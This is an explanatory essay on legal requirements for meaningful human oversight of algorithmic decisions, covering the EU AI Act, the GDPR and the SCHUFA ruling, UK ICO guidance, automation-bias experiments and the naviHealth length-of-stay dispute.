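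If a language model makes the same mistake consistently, one correction repairs every later case, which is easier than retraining hundreds of judges. But somebody has to notice the pattern first. The losing party in a private arbitration sees only its own award and cannot know whether fifty other people lost because of the same misreading.

Current models aren't as uniform as either side of this debate tends to assume. In the persuadability study, the verdict could depend on which model decided the case and which side's argument came first. Jonathan Choi, a critic whom Arbel and Hoffman cite, argues that the wording of the prompt also strongly affects models' legal judgments. Fixing the model, the prompt and the order would make the results more uniform, but the choice of order would still be arbitrary.

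A tribunal could instead have the model decide each case twice, reversing the order the second time, and send every case where the verdict changed to a person. For the large commercial models that Suttle and Lillis tested, that would be 11% to 18% of hard appeals, which is a manageable workload. The person should decide those cases from the parties' submissions before reading either of the model's drafts.

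## Laws that require a person able to intervene

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require a European court that uses AI to help it apply the law to have someone with the power to reject the AI's output. The older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to have a machine alone make serious decisions about them. Both laws rely on the assumption that a person with enough information and authority will correct the machine's mistakes, but most experiments testing this assumption have found evidence against it.

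### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI, to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Human oversight means that a person monitors the system and can intervene. Its purpose is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so an overseer has to consider more than accuracy.

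According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. One is to understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to notice when it behaves unexpectedly. To meet this requirement at the hospitals whose sepsis alerts jumped when COVID-19 arrived, someone would have had to watch the number of alerts.

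Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but people can know about the bias and still show it, as the physicians in Pakistan did after their training on AI. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road.

The third ability is interpreting the output correctly. A loan officer who sees the number 12 has to know whether it means a 12% chance of default or a place in the riskiest 12% of applicants. The fourth is the ability to override the system, by deciding in any particular situation not to use it, or by disregarding or reversing its output.

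Finally, the overseer must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar control that halts it "in a safe state". Reaching a safe state is the hard part. For example, a hospital can safely switch off its emergency triage software only if enough nurses are on duty to sort the patients without it.

Article 14 normally doesn't specify how many people must oversee a system. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can exempt policing and border control from this rule as disproportionate.

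### What the deployer has to add

The Act gives separate duties to the deployer, the bank, hospital or court that uses the system, because a provider can supply a good override button without knowing who will use it. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend it if it seems to present a serious risk. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the system's purpose. The deployer must also tell people when a high-risk system from the Act's main list helps make a decision about them.

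Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Six months is long enough to investigate a complaint but much too short to judge a loan officer's overrides, since many loans go bad later. Banks keep their logs under financial rules, which may require longer. An automatic log may also record what the system recommended but not why the officer disagreed.

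Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers. The provider has to make it possible for users to be aware of the bias, but much of the bias comes from workload and time pressure, which the deployer controls. They want technical standards under the Act to draw on current research into how people use AI, and to hold both providers and deployers to account.

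Fairness is harder to oversee than accuracy. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* gives the example of a hiring system whose provider has chosen a statistical measure of fairness. The employer's overseer isn't bound by that measure and has to consider EU discrimination law, which depends heavily on context and on judges' intuitions. If nobody can say for certain what the fair decision was, it is hard to show that the system's output led the overseer away from it.

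### Which systems count, and from when

An AI system can count as high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, and Annex I lists existing product safety laws, such as those covering medical devices. The table shows how the rules apply to the kinds of systems described so far.

| System | High-risk? | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Scores a person's creditworthiness | Yes, unless its purpose is to detect fraud | 2 December 2027 |
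| Recommends a credit line for a company | Not under the credit category, which covers only people | – |
| Sorts emergency patients by urgency | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Diagnostic software that needs outside approval as a medical device | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Helps a judge research the facts and law or apply the law to a case | Yes, and so is similar use in arbitration | 2 December 2027 |
| Drives a car | Vehicle-approval law governs it | No direct application |

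The Act treats road vehicles differently. It leaves them to the EU's vehicle-approval rules and requires the Commission to take requirements such as Article 14 into account when it writes new rules there. A robotaxi company in Europe would therefore answer to the vehicle authorities, and Article 14 would affect it only through any of its requirements that those rules adopt.

Most of these duties were supposed to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates. The law firm Steptoe notes that the delay covers the whole block of the Act containing the high-risk requirements, which includes Articles 14 and 26. The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14.

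Even after those dates, a bank may be able to keep an old system outside the rules. The Act's grace period for systems already on the market generally lasts until someone significantly changes their design. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amendments clarify which systems qualify. The grace period gives a lender some reason to leave an old credit model unchanged, even when it needs repair.

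### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision, which is one of the few direct ways a borrower can influence the outcome.

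The obvious way to avoid Article 22 is for one company to compute a score and another company's employee to make the decision, so that neither company has made a decision solely by machine. The EU's Court of Justice closed much of this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau.

A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, and she asked SCHUFA for the information behind it. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but kept the weights secret and argued that only the bank had made a decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

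The reasoning is practical. If the bank alone had made a decision, it would owe the woman an explanation it didn't have, and SCHUFA, which had the explanation, wouldn't be required to give it to her.

The court set no percentage for "strongly". Suppose a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants who score below its cut-off. The score has plainly decided those cases, even if an employee sends the letter. If loan officers look at payslips and approve 35 of the 100, the bank has a much better argument that its staff decide. A bank could therefore strengthen its legal position by encouraging overrides, including bad ones. A regulator who looked only at how often staff departed from the model would have counted even the Chinese loan officers' unprofitable changes as a good sign.

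### What explanation a person can demand

The second ruling, in February 2025, concerned a mobile phone operator in Austria that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit too weak. The GDPR entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the court had to decide what that means.

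It means an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on that person's data to reach that result, in a form the person can understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step in the computation is enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result.

Suppose an operator requires 600 points and a customer has 560. A missed payment lowered her score by 50 points and a recent change of address lowered it by 20. Without the missed payment she would have had 610 points and got the phone, but without the change of address she would have had 580 and still been refused. Given this explanation, she knows which record to check without seeing the rest of the formula. An American lender could run the same kind of test to find honest reasons for a refusal letter.

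Dun & Bradstreet also claimed trade secret protection. The court ruled that a company making this claim must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the individual's. Eric Loomis got no comparable review when he challenged his COMPAS scores in Wisconsin.

The AI Act has its own right to an explanation, in Article 86, which covers significant adverse decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems. The right applies even when a person made the decision with the system's help, so a bank can't avoid it simply by having an employee make the final choice.

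### When involvement is meaningful

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), considers a decision solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved. The rules on such decisions therefore still apply when a person simply presses "confirm" on everything.

In its guidance on recruitment, the ICO says that helping to design or configure a scoring tool doesn't count as involvement in the individual decisions. It also says that meaningful involvement has to reach every candidate, not only the high scorers. This matters because employers naturally read the applications at the top of the list, so no human looks at a good candidate whom the software wrongly put at the bottom.

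Employers often don't realise that they are making automated decisions. After conversations with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, the regulator concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions for part of the process, according to its report, as quoted by the legal directory Chambers.

On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for stronger law on AI. In its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI*, the committee said that having a human in the loop is not in itself meaningful involvement. According to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026), the committee is concerned about reviewers who lack the information or independence to scrutinise the result properly.

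The committee wants the government to write this into the rules on automated decisions and to give people enough information to challenge them. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* adds that a proposed oversight body could order remedies in individual cases without ruinous costs for the person complaining. The ICO, however, told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy weren't "insurmountable under the current legislation". The committee's proposals have no legal force of their own. The government's reply was due by 14 November, according to Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) in *AI & Human Rights*.

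Tom Crick, chief scientific adviser at the UK's digital and culture department, took up the committee's point in a personal capacity in *Human rights in the loop* (2026). He proposes three tests for human involvement: controllability, authority and contestability. He argues that if any of these fails, having a human in the loop may hide that the institution has handed the decision to the machine.

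Take an invented benefits office where software recommends which claims to refuse and an officer reviews them.

- **Controllability** concerns whether the officer can actually change the result in the time she has. If she must clear 200 files in an eight-hour day, she has 2.4 minutes for each, and a large override button won't help her much.
- **Authority** concerns whether she may act on her own judgement. If her manager queries every recommendation she reverses and none that she accepts, she will learn what the manager wants.
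- **Contestability** belongs to the claimant, who needs to know that software was involved, get reasons and have somewhere to take a challenge.

Most discussions of oversight leave out the last test. An officer with plenty of time and real independence could still misread a payslip, and the claimant is the person most likely to notice. Article 14's detailed provisions on the officer don't cover the claimant, who has to rely on Article 26, Article 86 and the GDPR.

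### Whether overseers catch the mistakes

None of these legal tests establishes that a well-placed overseer improves decisions. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) examined this in an online experiment with 292 people. Participants made predictions and could take a recommendation from either an algorithm or an equally accurate participant. Some had to accept the recommendation they chose unchanged, while others could monitor and adjust it.

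Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time. Being able to adjust its recommendations raised that preference by seven percentage points, consistent with Dietvorst and colleagues' findings. But people monitoring the algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate, and overall accuracy fell.

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose nine recommendations are off by 5 points and a tenth is off by 40, so the average error is 8.5. If one monitor leaves the nine alone and halves the error on the tenth, the average falls to 6.5. If another accepts the tenth but moves each of the nine 3 points in the wrong direction, the average rises from 8.5 to 11.2. The second monitor intervened nine times as often, so she would look more conscientious to an office that counted interventions.

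The participants were not professionals, and the experiment used one task with little at stake. In a summary for Oxford's law faculty, Sele and Chugunova say the balance probably depends on how reliable the algorithm is, how expert the monitor is, and whether the monitor can see the information behind a recommendation. Article 14 is meant to provide roughly these things. The experiment is therefore a good argument against letting just anyone oversee an algorithm, but a weaker one against using a trained overseer with access to the file.

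The timing of the recommendation may also matter. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants with support from a supposed AI system, shown either before or after they made their own judgement. Incorrect support made them less accurate, particularly when they saw it first. Asking overseers to write down their own view before seeing the machine's is easy to arrange, but it loses much of the time the machine was supposed to save.

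### Professionals and biased advice

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger test with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from one of two AI systems, either a generic one that discriminated or one programmed to be fair.

Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases whether it was biased or not. If oversight worked as a safeguard, they should have rejected the discriminatory advice more often. With the generic AI, human oversight didn't prevent discrimination. With the fair AI, decisions showed less gender bias, but the professionals' own biases still affected them. In interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

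The Centre has described this result in two rather different ways. An early account from the EU Policy Lab (2024) says that the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice. A later one, from the EU Policy Lab (2025), stresses that they were just as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one. The figure of 55% is compatible with both. Assume each decision was a choice between two applicants and that a share $f$ of decisions simply followed the AI, while the rest had nothing to do with it and matched it half the time by luck. Then

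$$f+\frac{1-f}{2}=0.55,\qquad\text{so } f=0.10.$$

On those assumptions, the advice determined only about one decision in ten. The professionals would then be poor overseers because they also discriminated when left to their own judgement. They weren't especially deferential to the machine, unlike the radiologists who copied a wrong rating.

There is also a more basic problem that better training wouldn't solve, which is that discrimination is usually invisible in a single case. A banker who sees that the AI has recommended a man over a woman can't tell whether it would have done the same with the names swapped. Someone has to run that test over hundreds of applications, as researchers did with the mortgage models. An overseer who looks at one file at a time will struggle to notice a pattern, however much authority she has.

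### Green's objection and some replies

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, thinks the whole approach is mistaken. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of which were passed or proposed legislation. According to *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), these policies restrict solely automated decisions, emphasise human discretion or require meaningful human input.

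His first complaint is that the evidence doesn't support any of the three. Most research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies require of them. His second complaint, which follows from the first and is more damaging, is that a government will more readily adopt an error-prone tool if it believes a human will catch the errors. The agency can say that the tool only advises, and the vendor can say that the agency's staff decide. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on a caseworker, who becomes what Elish called a moral crumple zone.

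*State v. Loomis* fits this description fairly well, because the court relied on sentencing judges to treat the risk score with caution even though nobody had shown that they could.

Green wants to move the main safeguard to an earlier point, not to remove the humans and leave algorithms in charge. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing why it should be part of the decision, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then have to be able to review that justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without democratic approval. A tool that violates fundamental rights would be rejected at this stage, regardless of who was going to supervise it.

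One reply is that Green's evidence describes people on average, and some overseers do better. Child-protection workers in Allegheny County, whose screening tool Green discusses, were less likely to follow the tool when its scores were wrong. Green could accept this, because his proposal only requires an agency to show that its overseers are more like Allegheny's workers than like the participants in Sele and Chugunova's study.

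Another reply is that people in the loop do more than correct errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), warn against the trap of responding to an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a human and expecting each to do what it is best at. But they also distinguish several jobs the human might have, such as slowing the process down, giving reasons or being answerable for the result. Someone who is useless at spotting a bad risk score may still be good at listening to a claimant. The law should therefore specify which job the person has, because different jobs require different training and amounts of time. Article 14 lists abilities but is rather vague about the job.

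Defenders of the AI Act can also point out that it doesn't rely on oversight alone. Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on data, accuracy and risk management, and Article 14 treats oversight mainly as protection against the risks that remain. Public bodies, and lenders that score people's credit, must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. This assessment partly meets Green's first stage, but it doesn't include the public vote or review he proposes. Article 14 also doesn't clearly oblige providers to test whether overseers catch errors. It does require that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", so a strict regulator could reasonably ask for evidence, such as results from a test with planted errors.

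The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, has moved closer to Green's view. Its September 2025 report lists common but flawed assumptions about human oversight, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

### Staff with a target to meet

An overseer can have the training, the case file and an override button but no real freedom to use them. The best-known allegation of this kind concerns naviHealth, owned by UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer. NaviHealth managed rehabilitation care, such as nursing-home stays after an operation, for older patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal health programme. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimated how long each patient would need to stay.

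In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had told naviHealth's staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the algorithm's prediction, and later tightened the target to 1%. Former employees said they risked being disciplined or fired if they departed from the target.

For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. No clinician can predict an old person's recovery from a broken hip that precisely. If the target applied to the average over a caseload, it would allow somewhat more room. A case manager with 20 such patients would have 400 predicted days and a margin of four. But giving one patient an extra week would exceed that margin by three days, which she could make up only by sending other patients home early.

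UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decided anything. It says the tool was a guide to help staff tell families and care providers what help a patient might need, and that coverage decisions followed Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan. Both accounts could be partly true. A doctor may have signed every denial, and the people preparing the files may have known what length of stay their managers expected.

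Patients and their families sued the company in federal court in Minnesota the same month. They allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that more than 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. The reversal rate covers only the patients who appealed, who at the alleged rate would be two of every 1,000 refused care. Those two probably had unusually strong cases, so their success is weak evidence about the other 998. The reversals do suggest that only a small share of the mistakes came to light.

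In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims but let two go forward, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. The patients can therefore argue that UnitedHealth broke a promise by letting an algorithm make them, without the court having to reinterpret Medicare law. The judge did not decide whether the algorithm made the decisions.

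California has since written a similar promise into law. Its Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another qualified professional may do so, after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. The law wouldn't have helped most of naviHealth's patients even in California, because federal rules largely displace state law for Medicare Advantage insurers. Federal officials told those insurers in 2024 that a predicted length of stay can't by itself justify ending coverage.

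Neither rule bans a target for how closely patients' stays match the forecast. An insurer could have a physician read every file and sign every denial, and still judge that physician against the target each quarter. In Europe, a regulator might argue that a person in this position lacks the "authority" that Article 26 requires. The deployer would reply that the same article leaves it free to organise its own staff. The regulator would need the performance reviews as well as the system's logs to settle the argument.
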